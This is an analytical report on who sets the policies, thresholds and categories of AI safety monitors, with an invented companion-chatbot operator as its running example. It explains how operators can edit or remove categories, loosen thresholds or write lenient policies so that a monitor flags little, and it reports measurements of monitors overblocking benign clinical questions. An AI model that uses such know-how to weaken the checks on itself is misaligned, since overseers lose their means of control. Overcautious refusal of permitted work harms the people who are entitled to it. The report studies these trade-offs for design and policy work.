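# Who configures an AI monitor: control over its policy, thresholds and categories

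## What is configured in an AI monitor, and who could configure it

An AI monitor is a classifier or model that checks what another AI system receives or produces, and flags, blocks or logs whatever breaks a set of rules. Companies run monitors around chatbots, coding assistants and image generators because the underlying model sometimes produces things its maker trained it not to, and because some users try hard to make it do so. Someone has to write the rules, which make up the monitor's policy, and decide how likely a violation must be before the monitor acts and what action it takes. Products differ considerably in who makes these decisions.

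Four parties could configure an AI monitor. The developer builds the AI model or the monitor, and the two often come from different companies. The operator deploys the AI system in its own product or work. European Union law calls this party the "deployer", while OpenAI's documents call it the "developer" because they are written for programmers at the customer's company. The user is the person who uses the deployed system, and the regulator makes rules for the other three. A party whose instructions the monitor follows is one of its principals, and a monitor can have several.

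Fernway, an invented company, rents a language model from a developer, gives it a name, a warm manner and a memory of past conversations, and sells it as a companion chatbot. Fernway runs a monitor over users' conversations with the chatbot and can reword the monitor's self-harm category, make it stricter or looser, or remove it.

Two American states already regulate companies like Fernway. New York has required operators of AI companions to take reasonable measures to detect and address expressions of suicidal ideation since November 2025, and California introduced similar duties in January 2026 (Davis Polk, *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*, 2025). In September 2026 California added "Adam's Law", which requires operators that admit children to document a crisis response protocol, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety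 Requirements*. But Wrigley and Hanson, in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, point out that many state laws require "evidence-based methods" for detecting risk when no widely accepted and consistently accurate method exists outside clinics. That leaves Fernway considerable discretion over wording and strictness.

### One message, step by step

Late one evening, a Fernway user types, "I keep thinking it would be easier not to wake up." The chatbot drafts the answer, "That sounds so heavy. I'm here, tell me about tonight."

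Fernway has already chosen whether the monitor checks the user's message, the chatbot's reply, or both. Meta's Llama Guard 4, a monitor that operators can download, can check either. According to the model card in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, checking the input catches trouble before the chatbot answers, while checking the output gives the chatbot a chance to handle a dangerous message well. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced violations more than output checks did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. For Fernway, input checks serve a crisis protocol, which needs to catch what the user writes, while output checks are for detecting replies that encourage harmful acts.

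The monitor then checks the text against its taxonomy, a list of harm categories. If the list omits self-harm, no category fits the user's sentence. Each category also has a definition, and small differences in wording can change the result. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first monitor of this line, defined self-harm so broadly that once a person expressed or implied an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources was a violation, "even if entirely supportive". Llama Guard 4's definition covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. Fernway's chatbot offered sympathy but no hotline, which is acceptable under the current definition but violates the 2023 one if the user's words imply intent.

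Definitions usually include exemptions. For example, OpenAI's category for sexual content excludes sex education and wellness. Fernway might exempt recovery stories or fiction. It could also use the same setting to exempt a whole class of customers, rather than a type of content.

Next comes the score. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a small classifier built to answer yes-or-no questions about content, has a clean version of the calculation. The classifier assigns a raw value to the word "yes" and another to the word "no", and software turns the pair into a number between 0 and 1:

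$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

The software compares $s$ with a threshold, the score above which the monitor treats content as a violation. Shieldstral's is 0.5.

A sensible threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the score $s$ is calibrated, so that about 30 percent of the messages scoring 0.3 belong in the category. Let $a$ be how bad it is to flag a harmless message and $b$ how bad it is to miss a real one. Flagging does less expected harm when $(1-s)a < sb$, which rearranges to $s > a/(a+b)$. Someone who thinks both mistakes are equally bad gets a threshold of 0.5, while someone who thinks a missed crisis is 19 times worse than a needless interruption gets 0.05. If the user's sentence scores 0.2, the second person would flag it and the first would not, even though they agree on what self-harm means. Setting a threshold is therefore a judgment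 about other people's risks as well as an engineering choice, and whoever sets it will tend to use their own $a$ and $b$.

A flag does nothing until someone attaches an action to it. Cloudflare, a network and security company, lets customers set each of 13 Llama Guard categories to Flag, Ignore or Block, separately for prompts and responses. Companion chatbots commonly respond to a self-harm flag with a canned message and a link to the American 988 crisis line (Sofi, 2026, *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*). In its moderation guide, OpenAI advises against treating a score as an automatic blocking decision and warns that even a refusal can trigger the monitor if it discusses the harmful subject. Fernway also needs a rule for whether to send a reply unchecked or hold it when a check fails and returns an error instead of scores.

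The monitor's record can go to a log that nobody opens, a reviewer at Fernway, the developer, or someone outside the company. From 2027, the California law described in Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* requires operators to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention annual reports on their crisis referrals and self-harm protocols. Filing a yearly report of this kind is very different from sending the alerts themselves.

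The remaining setting is the right to change all the others, and an operator can lack that right without noticing. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns customers that they may need to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores. Coop, a moderation tool documented by the open-source safety group ROOST, calls that service without pinning a model version, so its behaviour changes when OpenAI changes the default model. This risk has been mostly theoretical so far, because OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows that the September 2024 model was still in service in June 2026.

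### What each principal knows and stands to lose

The operator knows where the monitor is used. *Shieldstral* gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious damage on a mental health platform. The maker of a general-purpose monitor can't tell which of the two it is guarding. Fernway also knows its users' slang, their approximate ages and what its chatbot remembers about them.

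Fernway, though, has an interest both in catching crises and in not interrupting users. Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws* reports, from public budget materials, that civil penalties under New York's law can reach $15,000 a day. But Sofi describes an industry that measures itself by user retention and counts a three-hour conversation at two in the morning as a success. Every crisis message the monitor inserts interrupts such a conversation. Fernway therefore bears much of the harm from a false alarm but only part of the harm from a miss, since the person in danger bears the rest. This doesn't prove that operators set their thresholds too high.

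A developer sees many deployments but none of them closely. OpenAI trains its moderation model partly on de-identified real-world data and can measure where the model is weak. The information sheet of June 2026 scores each category by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many real cases a classifier finds and how many of its flags are right. A perfect score is 1. The general self-harm category scores 0.841, while the category for self-harm instructions scores only 0.673. These tests date from 2024 and used public samples, so they provide little information about Fernway's late-night conversations. A developer risks losing its reputation, its customers if the monitor annoys them, and sometimes a lot of money in lawsuits. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which builds and runs companion chatbots, settled several lawsuits brought by families whose teenagers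 had died by suicide.

Users know what they meant, while everyone else has to estimate it. They can die if the monitor misses them, and they can also be harmed if it intervenes too readily. Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that people confide in chatbots partly because no human is listening, and that fear of unwanted intervention already keeps some of them from calling crisis lines. The article is an opinion piece against heavier liability, and the users' reports of benefit it cites are weak evidence of how often chatbots help, but the harm it describes still belongs in $a$. Privacy belongs there too, because a monitor that looks for suicidal thoughts has to process inferences about a person's health, as Wrigley and Hanson note. Yet users seldom control any of the monitor's settings. Adam's Law gives parents control over a child's defaults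 for memory, notifications and time limits, but those are settings of the chatbot, not the monitor.

The regulator can compare companies and compel answers, usually after the fact. It risks public blame for a death that its rules might have prevented, but suffers little when an operator over-blocks to stay safe. It may also end up writing definitions, intentionally or not. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains that from January 2027 New York will bar companion features for minors that "endorse, promote or facilitate" suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. This wording is close to that of Llama Guard 4's self-harm category, which mentions only responses. New York's earlier law, however, concerns what the *user* expresses. Read literally, the stock category doesn't cover that, so Fernway might have to edit its self-harm category to comply.

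### How monitors take their settings

The settings reach a monitor in different ways. Llama Guard takes a category list in its prompt, OpenAI's moderation endpoint (a web service that other programs call) returns scores for the caller to threshold, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a complete written policy along with each piece of content. The choice between them already settles much of who configures what:

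| Setting | Llama Guard 4 | Moderation endpoint | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category list | Operator can edit Meta's 14 | OpenAI fixes 13; operator can disregard some | Operator |
| Definitions and exemptions | Operator can reword Meta's | OpenAI | Operator |
| Threshold | Operator, with some extra work | OpenAI for the flag, operator for the scores | Operator, mostly through the policy's wording |
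| Action and destination of alerts | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Updates to the model | Operator, who holds a copy | OpenAI | Operator, who holds a copy |

Llama Guard began in December 2023 as a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify conversations. Its prompt had four ingredients: the numbered categories with their descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the format of the answer. Inan and colleagues wanted the model to obey the list in front of it, so they altered the training data. In some examples they deleted categories at random that the content did not violate. In others they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". Removing a category therefore works as an off switch by design. (The labelled data was thin in places, with 89 prompts and 96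 responses on suicide and self-harm out of 13,997.)

The current version, Llama Guard 4, came out in April 2025 and keeps this arrangement. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prints the template, with a placeholder for the categories, and invites operators to customise the descriptions for their own uses. In Hugging Face's widely used software library, one parameter, `excluded_category_keys`, is enough to drop categories from the prompt, as the release note Hugging Face's *huggingface/transformers v4.51.3-LlamaGuard-preview* shows. Suppose Fernway rewrites the self-harm entry like this (the text is invented):

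```
S11: Self-Harm. If a user mentions wanting to die,
a reply that names no crisis line violates this category.
```

Given the evening's conversation, with an instruction to judge the chatbot's reply, the monitor should return two lines:

```
unsafe
S11
```

With Meta's own S11 text restored, the expected answer is "safe". Whether classifiers follow such edits has to be tested, and accuracy can fall when the policy differs from the one used in training. The output contains no score, but an operator can get one. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes how to do this for the previous version, by taking the probability of the first token (the first word or word fragment of the answer) as the "unsafe" score and applying a threshold to it.

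OpenAI's moderation endpoint has no place for a policy. Fernway sends the user's sentence and receives something like this, with invented numbers and most categories left out:

```
{
  "flagged": false,
  "categories": {"self-harm": false, "self-harm/intent": false},
  "category_scores": {
    "self-harm": 0.09,
    "self-harm/intent": 0.20,
    "self-harm/instructions": 0.01
  }
}
```

OpenAI divides self-harm into three categories: content that promotes or depicts it, content in which the speaker is engaging in it or intends to, and content that gives instructions or encouragement for it. Fernway can't change these categories. It can only ignore the `flagged` field and write its own rule, such as showing a crisis message whenever the `self-harm/intent` score exceeds 0.05.

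One reason to look past that field is that it has its own cut-off, which need not be 0.5. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a customer reports that the endpoint flagged an image for violence at a score of about 0.35, and wonders whether to set a separate threshold for each category. One post can't establish where the cut-offs are, but it does show a customer discovering one by accident. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), that scores now better represent the probability that content violates "the relevant policies", which are OpenAI's own. A score of 0.20 for intent therefore estimates how likely the sentence is to fit OpenAI's definition, not how likely this user is to be in danger tonight.

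OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gives the operator much more to write. OpenAI released it in October 2025 as a pair of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and does not serve them through its own interface. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models take the policy as text, work through it in a chain of reasoning that the operator can inspect, and return a verdict. The operator picks the policy and decides "how, if at all" to use the result. An ordinary classifier, as the announcement explains, is not given the policy itself but is trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled under it. The classifier learns from the labels where the line is, so moving the line means retraining it.

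The policy goes into the system message, the slot for standing instructions, and the content to classify goes into the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends sections for instructions, definitions, violations, safe content and examples. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens as the best length, though the models can cope with about 10,000, and it tells authors to avoid words like "generally" and to add a route to human review for ambiguous cases. An invented Fernway policy might contain these lines:

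```
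## VIOLATES (1)
The user describes a plan, a method or a date for ending their life.

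## SAFE (0)
Sadness, loneliness, or a wish not to wake up, with no plan.
```

For the evening's message the output could be:

```
{
  "violation": 0,
  "policy_category": null,
  "rationale": "The user voices a passive wish and states no plan."
}
```

Moving the phrase "a wish not to wake up" from SAFE to VIOLATES should reverse the verdict. Fernway could make that edit in a minute without retraining anything, and the product would have a self-harm policy either way. Wrigley and Hanson note that language models often recognise explicit statements about self-harm but frequently miss passive ones, so a policy that lists passive wishes under SAFE would make a known weakness part of the rules.

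Operators can start from ready-made policies, such as those OpenAI published in prompt form in March 2026 with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The initial set includes policies on dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals, and romantic or violent roleplay. It has no separate policy on suicidal ideation, so Fernway would still have to draft that one. OpenAI configures its own products in much the same way, through an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. After a launch, OpenAI often begins with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. For self-harm, it first runs small classifiers that catch nearly everything relevant, then uses Safety Reasoner to review what they catch.

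Monitors from 2026 mix these designs. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026) describe monitors with a large default taxonomy that the operator can narrow, extend or replace at the time of use. Shieldstral takes a written question and returns a numerical score. Fernway could ask it, "Does this message express a wish to die?" and choose its own threshold for the score. The input also has a field for the level of strictness, and the training examples ranged from instructions to flag borderline cases to instructions to flag only clear harm. Strictness therefore depends on both the instruction and the threshold, so an auditor who checked only the threshold could miss a lenient instruction.

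## The case for letting operators write the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard leaves almost every setting to the operator, and the organisations behind it count this as one of its main strengths. According to OpenAI, whoever deploys the model "always decides what policy to use", which makes the results more relevant to that company's product. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* has a more political version: organisations "don't have to adopt OpenAI's rules and standards" and can "self-determine" their own. Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, describes the design as "bring your own policies and definitions of harm". (ROOST spent months preparing the release with OpenAI, so it is hardly a neutral reviewer.)

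A company that supplies its own definition of harm decides what the monitor is for, and can use it on problems that aren't about safety in the usual sense. OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews.

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) makes the policy a parameter of each request. Every call to the monitor can include a short configuration that names the active categories and sets a threshold, $\tau$, between 0 and 1. The software derives a score from the words "safe" and "unsafe", much as Shieldstral's does from "yes" and "no", and flags the text if the score reaches $\tau$. A bank and a creative-writing platform could therefore use the same running model, with the bank looking mainly for leaked data and fraudulent advice and the platform switching off the political category.

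This gives the operator less control than gpt-oss-safeguard does, since the operator can select categories and strictness in a request but can't rewrite the definitions. Wang and Li also concede that different legal and cultural requirements call for region-specific fine-tuning, which is further training of the model that Wang's company sells as a service.

### One classifier in a clinic, a game and a school

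The most intuitive argument for operator control is that the same text can be harmful in one place and necessary in another. Suppose a clinic's transcription tool, a game studio's player chat and a school's homework assistant all use the same policy-following classifier, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Each receives the sentence "He said he'd kill me if I told anyone."

| | Clinic | Game studio | School |
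|---|---|---|---|
| Likely meaning | A psychologist is dictating a patient's account | A player is talking about a character | A pupil may be disclosing abuse |
| Suitable policy | Threats that a patient reports are safe | Threats within the story are safe; threats against real people are violations | Any sign that someone is threatening a pupil is a violation |
| Suitable action | Keep the sentence in the note | Let the message through | Answer the pupil and alert the member of staff responsible for child protection |

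A single verdict can't serve all three. If the monitor flags and blocks the sentence, the clinic's record is incomplete and the studio interrupts a harmless game. If it does neither, the school misses the disclosure. Blocking would also fail the school, because it would cut off a child who had just asked for help. The studio also needs a rule against selling cheats, which Meta's 14 categories don't include. Much of what operators want from their own policy is extra rules, not weaker filters.

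*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a gathering on openness in AI, argues that nobody can assure the safety of a system without an intended use in mind, because the acceptable level and range of harms in education "would drastically differ" from those in healthcare.

Most of the measurements come from medicine. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four monitors on 1,100 dangerous medical queries and 1,000 benign clinical questions. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model from the generation before Llama Guard 4, blocked 98.6 percent of the dangerous queries but also 7.4 percent of the benign ones. It wrongly blocked a question about which drug combinations control respiratory distress in dying patients and how to monitor their safety. OpenAI's moderation endpoint blocked only 0.2 percent of the benign questions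 but caught just 46 percent of the dangerous ones.

Li and colleagues also measured how blocking affected the answers. Without a monitor, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 1.6 percent of the dangerous queries. Adding Llama Guard 3 1B reduced this to 0.1 percent. But it also replaced nearly every careful answer with a blunt refusal, so a score for safe helpfulness, which rewards answers that withhold the harmful detail and still offer sound clinical guidance, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. A medical service might reasonably decide that the drop in unsafe responses doesn't justify losing that guidance. These tests compare products with one another, though, so they can't establish that a policy written by a clinic would have done better.

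*Bloom* (2025) describes such a policy for a health-coaching chatbot. The chatbot's designers found that most model providers' filters don't address risks such as unsafe exercise advice or remarks that set off worries about body image. They interviewed domain experts who tried to provoke bad answers, used the results to define five categories of harm, and built a separate prompt-based classifier for each. When a classifier flags a message, a second prompt rewrites it before the user sees it. The operator therefore chose both the categories and the action, and rewriting a message is gentler than blocking it.

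### What operators know, and what they answer for

OpenAI tells companies that use its ready-made policies that they are "best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products. An operator can learn how common violations are in its own traffic, which a distant developer usually can't. That rate affects what share of a monitor's blocks are correct. If a clinic's staff sent 100,000 questions, 100 of them dangerous, and the rates that Li and colleagues measured held there, Llama Guard 3 1B would catch about 99 of the dangerous questions and block roughly 7,400 harmless ones. Only about one block in 76 would be correct.

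The same fact changes what a score means. Say that a developer calibrated its scores on data in which a share $\pi_0$ of the texts were violations, while the share in the operator's traffic is $\pi_1$. If violations and harmless texts otherwise look the same in both places, the true probability $p$ behind a score $s$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

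When violations make up 10 percent of the developer's data and 0.1 percent of the clinic's, a score of 0.9 corresponds to about a 0.075 probability of a violation at the clinic. Someone who considers false alarms and missed violations equally bad would need a threshold near 0.99 instead of 0.5. But a developer could publish its scores and let each operator adjust for its own violation rate, so the argument supports operator control of thresholds much more strongly than operator control of definitions.

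Operators also hear about their errors, but more often about wrongful removals than about misses. A clinician whose note disappears will complain, but a pupil whose disclosure the monitor missed probably won't, and a studio learns about a missed cheat seller only if other players report the seller. An operator that tunes its monitor by complaints will tend to make it looser over time, even if it means well.

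Operators who write their own policy can also respond faster to new problems. A new cheat can spread through a game, or a new dare through a school, in days, and the operator can add a line about it to the policy the same afternoon. OpenAI recommends its policy-following models for emerging or changing harms, and for companies that lack enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk. Small operators usually lack those examples.

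One argument for operator control is that whoever is liable for a failure should have the means to prevent it. New York's law on AI companions puts its duties on operators like Fernway and backs them with daily penalties, and a company can't easily meet a duty through a category it isn't allowed to edit. Wang and Li make the related argument that businesses "must comply with heterogeneous regulatory and cultural standards". Liability is a good reason to let operators make a monitor stricter, but not looser, because a duty to detect suicidal users gives nobody a reason to detect fewer of them. The settlements by Google and Character.AI also suggest that operators don't carry the legal risk alone.

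### Whose values, if not the operator's?

People who label text for safety tests disagree about where harm begins, as Wang and Li's results show. Qwen3Guard, a monitor from Alibaba, puts borderline text in a "controversial" class, which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode treats as safe. Wang and Li score monitors by F1, which combines the share of violations found with the share of flags that are right, and is 100 for a perfect classifier. On ToxicChat, a test set of real queries to a chatbot, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another test set, it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. Its averages over six English sets were almost identical, at 84.3 in loose mode and 83.9 in strict mode, so a buyer who looked only at the averages would think the choice of mode hardly mattered.

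Some of this disagreement may come from careless labelling or differences in what the sets contain, rather than different values. Still, no single switch setting reproduces both groups' judgments, so a developer that locks it sides with one group.

A fixed policy in a popular monitor makes one developer's judgment the rule for every product that uses it, which is the worry behind ROOST's talk of self-determination. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* acknowledges that existing harm taxonomies probably over-represent the perspectives of AI developers and miss what matters to particular communities. In *open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon*, ROOST rejects the idea of a "one size fits all model" and wants organisations to adapt tools to their own communities.

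But when a studio writes its chat policy, players have no more say than they had when OpenAI wrote it, unless the studio asks them. The Columbia proceedings call for participation by the people a system affects, which operator control makes possible but doesn't guarantee. It does split one decision into many, so a mistaken definition in one policy no longer affects every product at once, and users who dislike a policy may be able to find a service with a different one.

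### What it costs to be refused

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, offers OpenAI's models with a content filter. Customers can adjust the filter's severity thresholds but need approval to turn it off. According to Microsoft's *content filters*, only "managed" customers could apply for full control, and no new customers could obtain that status at the time.

Andy Bell's company ran into this rule in spring 2026. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) wrote that the filter had rejected one of his team's prompts even though they had set it to block only high-risk material. They found nothing high-risk in the prompt and removed everything that anyone might misread, but the filter blocked it again. The company also expected its product's prompts to discuss subjects that the filter covers, and wanted to let them through. On 3 May, Bell reported that Microsoft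 had refused his application for modified filters, giving the reason "Unmanaged". He called the refusal "a serious blocker" after a year of development.

Bell's company, Trellis, is a five-person startup. According to Sheffield Digital's *Company spotlight*, its software transcribes school meetings about pupils who need additional support and drafts a plan for each child. Parents had told the company that teachers sometimes leave difficult conversations out of their notes, and Trellis set out to record everything discussed. A filter that rejects sensitive passages could cause those conversations to be left out again.

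This is one customer's account. Bell doesn't publish the prompt or name the category, and Microsoft didn't reply in the thread. Other applicants have reported the same reason for refusal, going back at least to a fintech company's case that Rahimi (2023) described in *Data Science*. Their complaints vary, though. Hussein (2025), in *Managed customers*, wanted the filter off because responses were slow. People who are happy with their filters don't post about them, so we can't tell from the forum how common the problem is.

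The medical complaints are more specific. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, was extending a transcription service to psychologists and psychiatrists when he found that the filter blocked phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied", which he says clinical records must include. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that the system can't inherently distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. She said that Azure supports narrow exceptions for controlled clinical settings, and suggested that in the meantime clinicians review or redact the text before it reaches the model. Elhanafy (2025) reported that the filter interfered with an agent he had built to detect and respond to self-harm.

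Some hospitals do get the configuration they need. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of GPT-4 through Azure at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, which runs five London hospitals. The default filter refused prompts containing language it classed as violent, and a custom configuration solved the problem. Physicians were then willing to sign eight of nine test summaries, five of them after minor changes. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* reports that Azure's filter prevented a usable answer for 3 of 200 emergency-department notes. That is only 1.5 percent, but the affected notes are presumably about violence or self-harm, where a gap in the record can matter most.

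Bell and Müller both asked for an entire protection to be switched off. Müller's examples would need only one exemption, perhaps "A clinician's record of a risk assessment is safe". A provider that offers only a few severity levels and an off switch gives customers no way to add that exemption, so those with a narrow problem request a broad exception. Letting customers write the policy could leave more of the protection in place.

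Microsoft accepts the argument from context in its own Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. An organisation's administrator can let selected staff turn off harmful-content protection for a conversation, and Microsoft gives law enforcement, legal review and social work as reasons to do so. Defences against prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the model's input) and biological risks stay on.

### Can a small operator write a good policy?

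A five-person startup may know its users well and still write a bad policy. OpenAI concedes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, because the work takes both subject expertise and a deep knowledge of AI. The results, it says, are gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement and overly broad filtering. Even a simple threshold setting is easy to misread. Wang and Li label thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as low, medium and high, but they also describe a "high" sensitivity setting, which flags text on weaker evidence and therefore needs a *low* threshold. An administrator who wants high sensitivity and chooses the high threshold will flag less text when he meant to flag more.

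Shared policies are the standard answer to the objection that operators would struggle to write their own. OpenAI and ROOST publish a blank template, a sample spam policy and the teen-safety policies. OpenAI developed the teen-safety policies with advice from outside groups, including Common Sense Media. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that without such material developers are often "starting from scratch".

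The teen policy on dangerous activities shows how a ready-made policy helps a beginner. The question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is acceptable, but adding "to try the challenge" makes it a violation. A reply that says an ear can be pierced with a needle and then gives "safety-first steps" is also a violation, because the reassuring words don't change the instructions. A school could adopt most of this policy unchanged, though it would need to say how the ban on unsafe experimentation applies to supervised chemistry lessons. Others can add to the collection. For example, everyone.ai, another adviser on the project, has written a policy on chatbots that encourage exclusivity and overreliance, which Fernway could use.

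Templates save operators more work in drafting a policy than in testing it. *Bloom* checked its five classifiers against 400 examples of its own and another 100 from ten outside researchers, and few small companies will do as much. OpenAI's guide recommends simulating a new policy before release to find definitions that are too broad. The simulation takes little work, but someone who understands the subject still has to read the results. Developers face the same difficulty when they write one policy for clinics, studios and schools, so operators' lack of skill isn't by itself a reason to prefer the developer's policy.

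Heavy use of templates would also bring back some of the uniformity that operator control was meant to avoid, although in a form that operators can read and edit. Torney hopes that the policies will "set a meaningful safety floor", but they don't set a strict minimum, because anyone who downloads them can delete a line.

### When the operator is the one to watch

All these arguments assume that the operator wants its monitor to work. Fernway might not fully want that, or might not want it at all. To keep conversations going, it could list passive wishes to die as safe, and its monitor would then report few violations while following the policy perfectly. Fernway's knowledge of its users would only help it choose the edit that protected its revenue. It could also ignore whatever the monitor did flag.

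*A Different Approach to AI Safety* warns against overemphasizing bad intent, since it attributes many of today's pressing risks to casual misuse, unsuitable deployments and well-meaning developers, whom better tools might help. But it also compares AI systems with cars, where a design that appeals to buyers can endanger other road users. Neither the buyer nor the manufacturer is malicious, but neither has much reason to protect pedestrians. Operators can also be far more powerful than Fernway. The Pentagon, for example, has demanded that AI companies permit all lawful uses of their models. Templates and local knowledge don't answer this objection, and the announcements by OpenAI and ROOST don't say who should check the policy of an operator that prefers not to know about problems.

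## The case for developers keeping some settings fixed

If an operator would rather not know about a problem, only someone else with access to the monitor can overrule it. The developer has that access when the operator rents a model instead of running its own copy, because every message passes through the developer's servers. The argument for using that access is that some harms fall on people outside the operator's business. If a hospital loses its records in a cyberattack, its patients have no contract with the company whose AI tool helped the attacker, so they can't complain to it or take their business elsewhere. On this view, the operator shouldn't be able to switch off detection of such harms, even if it makes every other choice about its monitor.

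### Harm to outsiders

Earlier, $b$ stood for the harm of a missed violation and $a$ for the harm of a false alarm. Let $b_{in}$ be the part of $b$ that falls on the operator and $b_{out}$ the part that falls on everyone else. An operator that counts only its own losses will use the threshold $t_{own}$, while someone who counts all the harm will use $t_{all}$:

$$t_{own} = \frac{a}{a+b_{in}} \qquad t_{all} = \frac{a}{a+b_{in}+b_{out}}$$

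Suppose a needless block causes a loss of 1, and a miss causes a loss of 4 to the operator and 9,995 to outsiders. Then $t_{own}$ is 0.2 and $t_{all}$ is 0.0001. If a request has a 5 percent chance of belonging to a weapons project, the operator will let it through, although anyone who counted the outsiders' losses would block it.

The gap disappears when outsiders have little at stake. A gaming forum's rule on cheating mostly affects the forum, so the developer has no reason to interfere. Fernway is a harder case because the person in danger is its own customer but bears most of the harm. If the developer's fixed list covered only harm to strangers, Fernway would control the settings for self-harm.

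Competition can widen the gap. Suppose two companies sell similar assistants to customers who dislike refusals. If one loosens its filter, it wins customers, and the other has a reason to follow. They could end up with roughly the market shares they started with, while outsiders face more risk. A fixed setting stops the companies from competing this way, which also helps a company that wanted to be strict but would have lost too many customers by being strict alone.

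Such a race among operators is hard to observe directly, but refusals clearly matter to buyers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's announcement of that model, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), presents a low refusal rate as one of its selling points. Developers therefore face the same pressure as operators, and one developer's fixed settings protect outsiders less if customers can move to a laxer rival.

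### What the developer can see

Some misuse is hard to recognise from inside a single product. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cut off several users whose activity resembled weapons research. One had reached Claude from an unsupported region through American virtual infrastructure and an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study its transmissibility and immune evasion. Such work can be legitimate, and Anthropic couldn't determine what the researchers intended. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports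 that Anthropic banned the accounts anyway, and that the scientists had disguised the purpose of their research.

Whoever sees the most requests is best placed to combine weak signals like these. Suppose 1 in 10,000 research projects is a weapons project, and each request is twice as likely to appear in a weapons project as in ordinary research. After one request, the probability of a weapons project is about 0.02 percent. Twelve independent requests multiply the odds by $2^{12}$, or 4,096, raising the probability to about 29 percent. If the same person spreads the twelve requests over four operators' products, each operator sees only three, which raise the probability to about 0.08 percent.

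The developer gets the higher figure only if it can link the accounts, which people who hide their location try to prevent. Real requests from one project also overlap, so twelve of them carry less information than this calculation assumes. The argument gives the developer a reason to keep and compare logs from many customers, which somewhat reduces their privacy, but not necessarily a reason to decide what each customer's monitor blocks.

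Anthropic has many records to compare. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, though we can't tell from that count how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over about eight months in seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The company shared some of what it learned with authorities and other firms.

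The developer also knows more about what its model can do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. A clinic or a game studio has no practical way to test for this. It might upgrade to a new model for better prose without realising that its old filter settings are dangerous with the new model.

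### Google's two layers

Google applies this division to its Gemini models. Its guide for people who build apps, *Understand and configure safety settings*, describes a fixed layer that guards against the gravest harms, and gives weapons, cyberattacks and the exploitation of children as examples. Google never switches this layer off. Customers can't modify it, but they can set a blocking threshold for each of four main categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

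Google's *Safety settings* explains that these adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the models' default behaviour adequate for most uses. An operator that never changes the settings therefore has only the fixed protections and whatever the model learned in training. Self-harm falls under the adjustable category of dangerous content, so if Fernway built its chatbot on Gemini, the chatbot would start without a self-harm filter, and Google wouldn't require one. The same guide also lists detection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety filters) as adjustable.

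One technical reason for a separate fixed layer is that these filters act only on the probability of harm, not its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though many people would consider the second sentence worse. A threshold on probability alone can't be stricter for more severe harms, so unlikely but severe harms need a separate rule.

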